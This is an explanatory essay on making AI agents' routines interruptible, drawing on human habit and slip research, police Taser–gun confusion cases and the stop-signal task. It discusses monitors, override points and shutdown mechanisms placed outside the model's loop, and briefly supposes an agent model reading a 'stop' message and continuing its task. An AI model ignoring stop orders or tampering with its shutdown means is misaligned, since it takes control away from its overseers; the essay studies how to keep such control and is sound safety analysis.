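# Making AI agents' routines interruptible: what research on overriding human habits can and cannot teach

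## Habits, routines and interruptibility in people and in AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in a loop: it reads the situation, chooses an action, has other software carry the action out, and reads the result. Agents answer email, write programs and change company databases. Much of this work repeats, so developers let an agent reuse a method that worked before. Such a method is an agent routine, whether it is stored in a script, a file of written instructions, or the record of what the agent did a few minutes ago. A routine saves time and money while the situation stays the same. When the situation or the user's wishes change, the agent can keep following the routine, and somebody or something then has to stop it. Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect or stop the agent at any point, and reverse its effects where possible.

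People also sometimes carry out a habit when they meant to do something else, and psychologists have long studied how they notice and whether they stop in time. That research could help decide where an agent routine needs a monitor (a process that watches for errors and can trigger an interruption) and where it needs an override. The similarity may be shallow, though. A driver's habit and an agent's script can both run when they should not, but the script is a file that anyone with access can read.

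### Habits, slips and mistakes

A driver gets into the car to go to a new office but, distracted, takes the route to the old one. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018) use this example in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* to define a habit as a learned action that a familiar situation, such as sitting in the car, sets off whether or not it serves the person's present goal. A goal-directed action, by contrast, depends on what the person wants from it now. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) explain in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when an outcome loses its value, goal-directed behaviour typically changes too, while a habit can persist.

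Experimenters can test for that difference. Watson and colleagues taught 23 people, over 144 trials, which of two keys to press for each of six fruit pictures to win another fruit hidden in a box. They then told participants that two of the six prizes would now lose them points, and showed the pictures again, allowing 1.5 seconds to press or hold back. A press for a penalised prize counted as a slip. The median participant made five slips in 72 opportunities, and one participant made 47. The median score on a later test of the pairings was 100%, so forgetting probably doesn't explain most of the slips.

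A person may slip because the old link between picture and key is strong or because the check against present goals is weak, and counting slips does not distinguish the two. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that longer training has repeatedly failed to produce more slips on tests of this kind, which counts against the idea that practice alone makes a habit. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, however, people had to replace one trained response with another, and after 4 or 20 days of training the old response came out more strongly, but only on trials that left little time to prepare. Habit in people therefore depends partly on timing, because the familiar response is ready before the check against present goals has finished.

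Driving to the old office is also a slip, which the psychologist Donald Norman defined as "the performance of an action that was not what was intended" (quoted in *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*). More specifically, it is a capture error, a slip in which a familiar action replaces a similar intended one, as when a police officer reaches for a Taser and draws a gun. In a mistake, by contrast, the person correctly carries out an intention that was wrong. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of an expense claim, where knowing the right figure but hitting the wrong key is a slip, and picking up the wrong receipts and typing their figures perfectly is a mistake.

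Slips and mistakes require different checks. Comparing an action with the intention behind it reveals a slip but not a mistake, because in a mistake the action matches the intention. Similarly, if an AI agent plans to delete one folder but its command deletes another, a program that compares the plan with the command can detect the error. If the agent deletes the wrong folder because it followed an out-of-date note, the plan and the command match, and only someone who knows the note is out of date can catch the error. In people, practice makes slips easier to overlook, because skilled users pay less attention to outcomes that should be routine.

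### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents follow much the same steps.

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. This text is the model's context.
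2. The model reads the context and produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as "list the files in this folder".
3. The harness runs the tool call.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and queries the model again.

An AI agent can make hundreds of tool calls to complete a single request. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent filing an expense claim. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask the user whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. No programmer wrote that step in advance, because an agent, as Anthropic defines it, directs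 its own process "rather than following a fixed script".

The way an agent's context is updated affects how a user can change the agent's course. A new instruction reaches the model only at the next query, so the model cannot act on it while a tool call is running. The new instruction also does not erase the old one. Codex adds to the end of the context and avoids rewriting earlier parts, because OpenAI's servers can reuse their previous computation only if the beginning of the text is unchanged. When a user changes the agent's permissions partway through, Codex appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old message in place, and the model has to give precedence to the later one. As a conversation approaches the context's maximum length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction. An early instruction then survives only to the extent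 that the shorter version preserves it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says users of the programming agent can interrupt its loop at any point. However, interrupting the loop may not stop work that is already under way. If the last tool call has already passed an email to a mail server, halting the model and the harness does not recall the email.

### Where a routine sits

The most rigid routine is a fixed script, ordinary code that performs the same steps in the same order. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks every week for a later alarm. A plain script costs almost nothing to run but is likely to break on the first request that names a different alarm. An agent can handle the new wording but works out the whole procedure again, which adds the same cost each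 time. The paper's compromise is a program that another agent writes from records of successful runs. Most of its steps are code, and it calls a model only to choose from a declared list or write free text. A person can inspect the whole program before it runs.

Skills and memory files leave more decisions to the model. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. At the start of a session, the harness puts only each available skill's name and short description into the context. The model opens the full skill when the description looks relevant. A memory file is less structured and may hold preferences, facts about a project or lessons from earlier sessions.

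*SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), formally defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C determines whether the skill applies, given the agent's current observations and goal. The policy π picks each action from the observations and the history so far. The termination condition T determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not, and R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls it. A human habit responds to the situation alone, but C also takes the goal as an input, so in theory a skill is goal-directed.

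C is often just a model's judgement of a short description, and that judgement can be poor. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, enlarged the pool of skills available to an agent from 5 to 100 and found that the precision of its choices, measured against the task's own skill, fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Task success stayed stable, partly because related skills can also help. Wrong choices of skill are therefore common and often harmless, which makes the harmful ones harder to pick out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn of one harmful case, in which an agent distils a skill from a single success and replays it in a situation where it no longer fits.

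The last place a routine can form is the conversation. The harness sends earlier tool calls back to the model at every query, so the agent's recent steps serve as an example for its next ones, and it can keep repeating a call that has stopped working. Nobody wrote or approved this routine, and it isn't stored in a file that a user could delete. It disappears when compaction drops it or when the user starts a new conversation.

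### Why developers want routines

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested their compiled programs on three families of everyday tasks, using requests that had not been used in compiling. The programs solved every request, and they were 76 times faster than the agent at 1/98 of the cost. Compiling took three to five minutes and recovered its cost after 31 to 50 runs. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, did something similar with skills. Normally a request took a median of 14 model calls, many of them for mechanical work such as copying a value from one output into the next command. Turning that work into programs cut the text the models processed by 74% to 81%, with comparable results.

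Routines also make agents more reliable. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 combinations of model and harness the same 87 tasks with and without human-curated skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. A little of that gain is an artefact of the grading. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) examined the benchmark's code and found three tasks whose graders required something that the skill mentioned but the task description did not, such as a particular map projection. When they left those tasks out of their own reanalysis, the mean gain fell from 17.6 to 15.3 percentage points.

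In SkillsBench, agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, but that finding soon became outdated. In October 2026, *Skill∞* (2026) reported a pass rate of 60.7% with automatically optimised skills, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% with none. Agents can now write useful routines, and people will have read fewer of the routines that agents run.

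When Jiang, Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without skills, they attributed 65.7% of the skill cases to a steadier procedure and only 4.5% to new facts. Skills are therefore valuable mostly because they make the agent repeat what it did before, but such repetition is also how routines misfire. Routines cut costs by removing model calls, and each call is a moment when the agent could have read a new instruction or noticed a change. In the system that Ni and colleagues built, programs run back to back, and the model regains control only when the plan needs its input or judgement, or when a program fails. A cheaper routine tends to have fewer override points (places where a person or a program can halt or change what happens next) unless its designer deliberately puts them back.

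### What interruptibility requires

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Principle 8 of that report, interruptibility, requires that human operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely and at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

The report advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with the privileges of the surrounding system. This is because the word "stop" in the context is just more text, which the model processes at the next query and may not act on, while a harness can refuse to run further tool calls whatever the model outputs. The report also recommends several degrees of intervention, which are slowing the agent down, pausing it, isolating it and shutting it off. It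 makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

This advice fits some of the four powers better than others. Pausing and stopping can work entirely from outside the loop, but redirecting requires adding the new goal to the context, because the model can't receive it any other way. Reversing depends on the outside software. A file system with backups can restore a file, but a mail server cannot unsend a message that someone has read. Principle 8 sets out what an agent should allow but doesn't show that current agents allow it, because it draws on regulations and developers' published practices rather than measurements of how often stop orders succeed.

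### Four questions about an interruption

The driver has to notice the wrong turn with the same distracted mind that made it. An agent can have a separate monitor, but the monitor can only catch errors that leave a detectable sign. Ni and colleagues first tried compiling programs from the written skill alone, before they began compiling from recorded runs. On 32 of 84 tasks, a program failed visibly, and the model took over and recovered. On another 10, a program returned a wrong answer without any error message, and 9 of those runs scored zero.

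A stop order may pass through the context, where the model has to read it and comply, or go directly to the harness or the outside software. These routes differ in their delays and in how they fail.

Every action has a point of no return, after which a stop order can no longer prevent it. A driver can turn round at almost any junction, but an agent's delete command may leave only a fraction of a second in which to stop it.

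Halting a routine can leave its work half done, and restarting it may also do harm. If a time limit cuts off one of Ni and colleagues' programs, the system runs that program again when the plan resumes. This is harmless for a calculation but could submit an expense claim twice. Ding and colleagues, who surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory, call rollback (restoring an earlier state) the rarest capability.

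## Police officers who drew a gun instead of a Taser: how capture errors happen

Some human slips cannot be undone. Early on 1 January 2009, Johannes Mehserle, a Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) police officer, was trying to handcuff 22-year-old Oscar Grant, who lay face down on a station platform in Oakland, California. Mehserle drew his handgun and shot Grant in the back, and Grant died hours later. At his trial, Mehserle testified that he had meant to use his Taser, an electric stun weapon, because he thought Grant might be reaching for a gun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former BART officer convicted of involuntary manslaughter*, the prosecutor asked for a murder conviction and pointed out that Mehserle never told his colleagues that night that the shooting was an accident.

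The jury convicted Mehserle of involuntary manslaughter in 2010. KQED reported that he served about a year of his two-year sentence. The California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in *People v. Mehserle* and treated the verdict as a finding that the shooting was criminally negligent and not accidental. Criminal negligence does not require an intent to kill, so the verdict is consistent with Mehserle having reached for the wrong weapon.

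In April 2015 Robert Bates, a 73-year-old volunteer deputy in Tulsa, Oklahoma, shouted "Taser! Taser!" and shot Eric Harris, who was already on the ground. A police sergeant, Jim Clark, told a news conference that Bates had broken no law and attributed the shooting to "slips and capture", according to the news site The Frontier. A jury convicted Bates of second-degree manslaughter, and he received a four-year sentence. Six years later Kimberly Potter, a police officer in Brooklyn Center, Minnesota, also shouted "Taser" before she shot Daunte Wright with her handgun during a traffic stop. A jury convicted her of first- and second-degree manslaughter, and she received a two-year sentence.

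"Slips and capture" is another name for a capture error. The Frontier traces the idea to the psychologist James Reason, and its use in police shootings to William Lewinski, a consultant who worked on Mehserle's defence and says he has interviewed or advised more than 2,000 officers involved in shootings. Lewinski's company, the Force Science Institute, sells training and expert advice. *What Litigators Need to Know*, a guide for lawyers, reports that researchers have questioned whether the company's methods are scientifically valid. During the Potter case, FOX 9's *Slips and Capture* quoted an expert named McClure, who had looked for peer-reviewed research on "slips and capture", found none, and did not think the idea was ready for the courts.

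McClure's objection is sound if it concerns police shootings, but psychologists have studied capture errors in general since the 1970s. Most of their evidence comes from distracted people in kitchens and offices, so it may not apply to an officer in a struggle, who is alert and probably frightened. Nobody can observe the officer's intention directly, but a shout of "Taser!" before the shot is better evidence of it than testimony at a trial, because the officer doesn't yet have a mistake to excuse.

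### What the collections of slips contain

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted slips by the stage at which something went wrong.

- The person may specify the intention too loosely. Someone who means to put the lid on the sugar bowl puts it on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Norman calls this a description error.
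- The wrong action pattern may become active, or the right one may fade. Capture errors belong here. Norman's example is a person counting pages at a copying machine who had recently been playing cards and went on from "8, 9, 10" to "Jack, Queen, King".
- An active pattern may go off at the wrong moment. A runner who was counting steps and planning to greet a woman ahead answered her "Good morning" with "Thirty-three".

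The categories overlap, and Norman argues that most slips have several causes. Drawing a gun instead of a Taser could be a capture error if the officer had practised the gun draw far more often. It could also be a description error, since "draw the weapon and fire" fits both weapons. Making the two look and feel different should help against a description error, but it may do little against a capture error, in which the whole practised sequence runs to its end.

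Reason became interested in slips when he was making tea, the cat demanded food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. He and his colleagues then asked people to keep diaries of their absent-minded actions. As he recounts in *From little slips to big disasters*, republished in 2017, about 40% of the recorded slips were "strong habit intrusions", his term for what Norman calls capture errors. In these slips, people carried out an intact sequence of actions from another activity. They rated that activity as one they had done often and recently, and said it shared places, movements and objects with what they had meant to do. Slips happened mostly in familiar surroundings, during well-practised tasks, while the person's attention was elsewhere.

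The 40% is a share of the slips that people noticed and wrote down. Norman declined to give any percentages for his own collection, because observers choose what to record and their records are incomplete. Slips are common, though. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, which repeated Reason's study, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips each in a week. Those who felt more stressed did not record more slips, so the study doesn't support the idea that stress causes them. But everyday stress is a poor substitute for the stress of a violent arrest, and Reason himself holds that stress makes errors more likely without being necessary or sufficient for them.

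In *Human Error* (1990), Reason called the typical case a double-capture slip. A worry or distraction captures the person's attention, and then the strongest habit available at that point captures the action. A change of plan or circumstances makes this more likely, because the habit would otherwise have been correct. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives a fatal example from Wales in 1982. A bus driver took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

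### The Norman and Shallice model

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) propose two levels of control to explain why a habit takes over when attention is elsewhere. At the lower level, each familiar action has a schema, which is stored knowledge that can run the action. A schema's activation rises when a larger schema activates it ("drive the car" activates "brake" and "steer") and when the situation matches its trigger conditions. Schemas that need the same hand or the same memory inhibit one another, a competition Norman and Shallice call contention scheduling. A schema is selected and takes control when its activation exceeds its threshold. It keeps control, even if its activation falls, until it reaches its goal, something blocks it, or it is actively switched off.

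The upper level, the supervisory attentional system, monitors what is going on and can raise the activation of a wanted schema or lower that of an unwanted one, but it never selects an action itself. When attention moves away, the activation returns to its normal value. Norman and Shallice think people need this system to plan, deal with unexpected errors, perform actions that are new, poorly learned, dangerous or difficult, and overcome strong habits. It is slow and can supervise only a little at a time.

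Norman's own example of a capture error is a drive home from the university on which he means to stop at a fish shop. The intention activates the schema for driving home, along with the schemas for steering, braking and following the usual route. Both routes are the same up to a certain junction, so the plan needs only one new schema, for turning off there, and he has no sign of a conflict until he reaches it. At the junction, the familiar view closely matches the trigger conditions for the usual turn. He has had little practice at the new turn, so its schema needs extra activation from the supervisory system at that moment. If he is absorbed in talking to a passenger, the new schema doesn't get that activation, the usual one crosses its threshold, and he drives home without stopping at the shop.

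The same account could explain why an officer reaching for a Taser during a struggle draws a gun instead. Both draws begin with a reach, the officer's attention is on the suspect, and the officer may have practiced drawing the gun more often. The officer needs supervisory control because the situation is dangerous, but may not have enough time to exercise it. A capture error is therefore possible in such cases, though these conditions don't establish that one occurred.

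The errors of people with frontal lobe damage provide some evidence for the model, because they are what one would expect if the supervisory system had failed. Norman and Shallice report that in a card-sorting test, such patients tend to keep sorting by the old rule even after the examiner tells them they are wrong. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* (Niki, Kumada and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient with right frontal damage who had to wrap a present while a calligraphy set lay on the table. The patient first wrote out a list of gifts in calligraphy, which no healthy participant did. Cooper and Shallice, in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, also built a working computer model of the lower level, so the theory is at least precise enough to simulate.

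The model's most useful idea for AI agents may be to place a check at choice points, where one familiar sequence could continue in several ways. Botvinick (2005) notes that Norman and Reason both put the check there. An agent's routine also has such points, for instance where the steps for archiving a folder and for deleting it diverge. The idea of competing schemata applies less well to agents. Reason remarks that people would not have this problem if schemata were passive, like computer programs that act only on orders from above. A stored script is passive in this way. An agent can choose a skill that does not fit, but the skill file does not grow stronger with use, as a habit does.

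### A laboratory study

Diaries cannot show what triggers a capture error, because nobody controls the circumstances. Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, began with a chance finding from clinical tests. The people tested had one minute to say words beginning with "p" and then another to name animals. The researchers reviewed 52 people's records and found four who, while naming animals, happened to name one beginning with "p" and then went back to saying "p" words that were not animals. Three were patients with frontotemporal dementia, and the fourth was a healthy 70-year-old lawyer.

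The researchers then tried to provoke the same kind of error in 101 healthy adults aged 18 to 90. An experimenter read out short lists of digits, or of digits and letters, and participants repeated them according to a rule that changed after each block of 30 lists. For example, they might repeat digits in the order they heard them in one block and in reverse in the next. In every block after the first, six lists had the same correct answer under the current rule and the previous one. The list 2-8-8-2, for instance, is the same forwards and backwards. If such a list reactivates the old rule, people should make more errors on the next list.

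Error rates were higher on lists that came straight after a double match than on ordinary lists. The effect appeared with lists of four items but not two, and it was clear in only one of the three tasks, the one in which people repeated letters and digits in reverse order.

Four different items can be arranged in 24 orders, of which one was correct and one was what the old rule would have produced. Surprisingly, participants hardly ever gave the old rule's answer, and in one task they never did. The double match seems to have disturbed their use of the current rule without making them follow the old one. Roca and colleagues suggest that a complete takeover by the old rule may be common only in clinical populations.

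This is weak support for capture in healthy people, but the test was mild. Thirty trials do not make a strong habit, and nothing distracted the participants. In Hardwick's experiment, where people had practised for days and had little time to prepare, they did produce the old response itself. A convincing laboratory study of the Taser cases would also need a heavily practised draw, a rarely practised one, and a participant under pressure. Roca and colleagues note that little research has examined what makes healthy people prone to such errors.

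### How people notice a slip

Someone has to notice an unintended action before anyone can interrupt it. The psychologist Abigail Sellen collected nearly 600 everyday errors in a diary study, and her *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) sorts the ways people noticed their own errors into three groups.

In action-based detection, the person notices something wrong with the action itself. A typist can feel that a finger has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. In outcome-based detection, the person notices the slip from its result. One of Norman's informants poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee and found the remains of the juice. The third way is through a limiting function, when something in the world blocks the next step, as when the wrong key does not open a door. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and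 colleagues, 2005), a review of this research, adds that another person may also point out the error. It reports that people usually catch slips through the action, but can detect mistakes only through the outcome or with outside help.

*Error-detection, task characteristics, and some consequences for software-design* (Zapf et al., 1994) reports that computer users in a field study detected 96.5% of their errors, a higher rate than in laboratory experiments. Blavier and colleagues cite a study in which people recovered from up to 90% of the errors they had detected themselves, while observers detected only 30% of errors. Observers also spotted mistakes more easily than slips, perhaps because they could judge a plan but did not know what the person had meant to do. A program that monitors an agent has the same difficulty unless the agent records its plan before acting.

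None of these rates measures how soon people notice an error, which is what matters when an action can't be undone. Potter fired before she exclaimed that she had grabbed the wrong gun. People cancel some wrong movements so early that an onlooker sees nothing, but Norman also describes slips that people noticed just before they happened and still could not prevent.

A check can also fail because it tests the wrong thing. Norman tells of a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but said "window". The passenger was confused, and the driver repeated the request several times without hearing the error. Norman explains that the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, not whether it was the right word. He concludes that people need separate checks at several levels, from the movement of a muscle up to the purpose of the action. Likewise, a monitor that only checks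 whether an agent's delete command ran without an error will not detect that the command deleted the wrong folder.

### Preventing the slip by design

Mehserle's two weapons already differed in most of the ways a designer might suggest. The California Court of Appeal describes a black handgun and a bright yellow Taser, with the gun weighing more than three times as much. Releasing the gun from its holster took at least three separate movements, according to Rains Lucia Stern St. Phalle & Silver, the law firm that defended him. If his account is true, none of this stopped him from drawing the wrong one. Colour helps only if the officer looks at the weapon, and he can't feel its weight until it is in his hand. The holster's catches may not have been an obstacle, because an officer who practises drawing the gun also practises releasing them.

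There is somewhat better evidence that the position of the holster matters. Police Magazine reports that Taser trainers strongly advise wearing the Taser on the side of the weaker hand, or angled so that the officer reaches across the body for it. At Mehserle's trial, the defence presented six earlier cases of officers who had confused the two weapons, and the prosecutor noted that all six had worn both on the same side. The model would predict this, since the two draws then share most of their movements. But nobody compared the six with the number of officers who wore their weapons that way without incident, so the cases cannot be used to estimate the risk.

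Mehserle's Taser was on his left, set up for a cross-body draw with his right hand. Greg Meyer, a retired Los Angeles police captain, testified that officers in every other known case had also used their dominant hand, according to *Some Thoughts on the Trial and Verdict*, published by PORAC LDF, a legal defence fund for police officers. That suggested a stricter rule requiring officers to draw the Taser with their weaker hand. Potter's holster was set up that way in 2021, with the Taser on her left for her left hand, but she drew her gun with her right. Separating the two draws may make the slip rarer, but it evidently can still happen.

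Norman calls a design that prevents a person from continuing until they correct an error a forcing function. *Human Error*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alberta, gives the example that many cars will not shift out of "park" unless the driver is pressing the brake, however distracted the driver is. No trial is needed to show that such a design stops the one error it blocks, because it makes that error impossible. But this does not show that it reduces accidents overall, because people may find a way round a block that annoys them, and the slides cite no measurements.

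The block also has to be on the dangerous action. Mehserle's Taser had a manual safety switch and his handgun did not, so an officer who drew the handgun by mistake would have met less resistance than one who drew the Taser. An agent's tools would have the same flaw if archiving a folder required confirmation but deleting it did not.

A confirmation is weaker than a forcing function because it still allows the wrong action after one more step. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives the example of a capture slip in which a person closes a document after an hour of editing, a box asks whether to close it without saving, and the person clicks "Yes" without thinking. The click has become part of the routine for closing documents. Software that kept a copy of the unsaved text would protect this person better than a second box, because it does not depend on their attention at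 the moment of the slip.

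## The stop-signal experiment: when an action can still be stopped

Kimberly Potter exclaimed that she had grabbed the wrong gun only after she had fired it. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how early a warning has to come to prevent an action. Participants press a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow. On a minority of trials, a tone or a second picture shortly after the arrow signals them not to press. They usually succeed in stopping if the signal comes soon after the arrow and fail if it comes just before the press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends giving the signal on a quarter of trials and telling participants not to wait for it, because waiting changes what the task measures.

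### A race between going and stopping

*On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (Logan and Cowan, 1984) gives the standard explanation. The arrow starts a "go" process that leads to a key press, and the signal starts a "stop" process. Both run at once, and the person presses the key only if the go process finishes first. Logan and Cowan meant their theory to cover more than laboratory signals. An error during an action can also start a stop process, which may finish too late.

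Let T be the go time, measured from the moment the arrow appears. If the signal comes after a delay d and the stop process takes a time s, stopping is complete at d + s. The person fails to stop if the go process finishes before then:

P(failing to stop) = P(T < d + s)

Suppose a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds (ms) and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and the stop time is always 200 ms. If the stop signal comes at 200 ms, stopping is complete at 400 ms, one standard deviation below the mean go time. The person responds before then, and so fails to stop, on about 16% of trials. The table gives the results for longer delays, and for the same person responding 100 ms more slowly.

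| Signal delay | Stopping complete at | Failures if the mean go time is 500 ms | Failures if the mean go time is 600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 16% | 2% |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% | 16% |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% | 50% |

The slower responder has the same stop process but stops far more often. As Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018) point out in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, someone who often fails to stop may therefore just be quick to act, rather than bad at stopping.

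Nobody can time a stop directly, because a successful stop leaves no key press to record. Experimenters instead calculate the stop time from the formula. If a person fails on half the trials at a delay of 300 ms, then d + s must equal their median go time of 500 ms, so s is 200 ms. To find the delay at which people fail half the time, the computer usually lengthens it by 50 ms after each successful stop and shortens it by 50 ms after each failure. *Comparing anticipatory and stop-signal response inhibition* (2023) reports an average stop time of 244 ms on the standard task, so the 200 ms in the example is slightly fast but realistic.

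### Where the model fails

Real stop times vary, but this changes the failure rates only slightly. If the stop times in the example had a standard deviation of 50 ms, the rates would be about 19%, 50% and 81%.

The model also assumes two kinds of independence. The go time on a given trial must be unrelated to the stop time, and the signal must not change the speed of the go process. If both assumptions hold, responses on failed stops should be faster than ordinary responses, because only the quicker go processes finish before the stop process. In the example with a delay of 300 ms, they would average about 420 ms, compared with 500 ms for ordinary responses. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating a stop time for anyone whose responses on failed stops are slower than their ordinary responses.

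*Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett and colleagues, 2021) found that the assumption often fails when the signal comes very soon after the arrow. This happened with sounds and pictures, and with hand and eye movements. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues, 2023) ran four checks and found no such violation, possibly because participants only had to respond to simple arrows. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026), which had people compare numbers instead, found more violations on the harder comparisons.

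In *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, Verbruggen and Logan (2015) studied people who had to stop for some signals and ignore others. They concluded that deciding whether to stop draws on the same limited mental capacity as the main task. The race model therefore works best when the main task is easy and the signal always means "stop".

Sometimes the signal does not start the stop process, which researchers call a trigger failure. Verbruggen and colleagues note that people sometimes press the key even when the signal appears together with the arrow, when they have plenty of time to stop. If 5% of signals had no effect in the worked example, the failure rate at a delay of 200 ms would rise from 16% to 20%, and no signal, however early, could bring it below 5%. Similarly, sending an AI agent the message "stop" earlier doesn't help if its model reads the message and continues its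 task.

### The point of no return

In the race model, a signal comes too late when the time left before the press is shorter than the stop time. In the example, a signal at 300 ms cannot prevent a press at 450 ms, because only 150 ms are left and stopping takes 200 ms. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* summarises an experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues that found a similar limit for movements people started on their own. A computer detected the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement and used it to time a stop signal. Participants could still cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement would have begun.

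A movement may still be stoppable during the 200 ms before it begins, since the stop process itself takes up most of that time. *Looking before you leap* divides a response into an early part that a person can still cancel and a later "ballistic" part that can't be stopped. According to Matzke and colleagues, the ballistic part is very short. *In search of the point of no return* (De Jong, Coles and colleagues, 1990) recorded brain and muscle activity in six people and found that they could interrupt a response at any time. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) did find a limit, but only after people began to move. The force of their hand on a sensor dropped as they started the movement, and they could still halt it if the force had not fallen below a certain threshold.

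The point of no return therefore depends on both how soon the action becomes final and how long the stop takes. It also varies from one movement to the next, and it may be impossible to tell whether a particular movement has passed it. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* concludes that a computer should not trigger critical actions directly from a detected intention, because the person could have used the time saved to reconsider.

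### Stopping one step of a practised sequence

The stop-signal task usually tests single key presses, but making tea, drawing a gun and most agent routines involve several steps. In *Effects of proactive control and reward incentives*, Dodds, Falcon-Hernandez and Wilson (2026) therefore had people learn a sequence of six key presses. Participants rested their fingers on six keys while six blue squares appeared one at a time, each showing which key to press. The order never changed. On one trial in nine, one of the squares was red, and participants had to skip that press and then continue. Pressing the usual key anyway counted as a habit error.

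In the first experiment, 40 people completed six blocks of 54 trials. In half the blocks, the word "Stop" appeared at the start of any trial that contained a red square. This warning did not show which step would have the square. Participants made habit errors on 30.5% of red squares without the warning and on 8.6% with it.

The 30.5% failure rate is surprisingly high. The red square appeared in place of the blue one, so the signal had no delay. In the worked example, such a signal would fail only about once in a thousand trials. Dodds and colleagues think each press in a practised sequence triggers the next. If so, the go process may already have been under way when the red square appeared.

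They explain the benefit of the warning by distinguishing reactive from proactive control. Drivers use reactive control when they are about to open the car door, see a cyclist in the mirror and stop. They use proactive control when they know the road is full of cyclists and open the door slowly, ready to stop. Participants similarly slowed down when warned, with a median press on the steps before a red square of 450 ms, compared with 384 ms without a warning. Those who slowed down more because of the warning also tended to avoid more errors (r = 0.43).

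The warnings also made people faster when no red square was coming. The median press took 335 ms in blocks with warnings and 375 ms in blocks without them. People who could rely on a warning didn't have to be careful all the time. The designer of an agent routine could similarly mark the risky steps in advance and let the others run at full speed.

Participants still made errors after a warning, perhaps because they sometimes overlooked it. To find out, Dodds and colleagues announced every red square in the second experiment. The 51 people in the analysis made habit errors on 14.5% of red squares. Among the 43 who made at least one error, the median press took 330 ms on ordinary trials, 401 ms before an error and 462 ms before a successful stop. They evidently noticed the warning on many of their error trials but did not slow down enough.

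People made more errors when the red square came at step 2 than at step 1, but errors did not clearly increase at later steps. If people had gradually forgotten the warning during a trial, errors should have kept rising. A single increase fits better with the idea that each press triggers the next, because only the first press has no press before it.

Errors also became more frequent over the six blocks, while ordinary presses became faster. Both changes would be expected if practice made the sequence more automatic. By contrast, longer training on other tests has repeatedly failed to produce more slips. But in this experiment, the people who sped up most were not the ones whose errors increased most, and Dodds and colleagues could not rule out tiredness or a loss of motivation.

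The third experiment tested whether people could do better when paid to. Every red square again came with a warning, but in half the blocks a picture of a five-pence coin appeared with it. Participants earned 5p if they completed that whole sequence correctly, including the stop. Habit errors fell from 8.33% without the reward to 4.24% with it. Each of the 38 people in the analysis saw 18 red squares in each condition, so the average fell from about 1.5 errors per person to 0.8. The difference was statistically significant, but it is a small one to draw conclusions from.

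The reward also slowed presses before a red square from 459 to 479 ms, but left ordinary presses unchanged. Dodds and colleagues suggest that preparing to stop takes time and effort, so people prepare only as much as seems worthwhile. Slowing down may not fully explain the improvement, because the link between how much a person slowed and how much they improved fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

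In the race model, proactive control can help by delaying the go process, as in the last column of the table. It may also make stopping faster, since Doekemeijer and colleagues found that people stopped faster when stop signals were frequent. Reactive control must still stop the action when the red square appears. A warning gives it more time, but some errors remain, possibly because of trigger failures.

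### Watching for a habit in daily life

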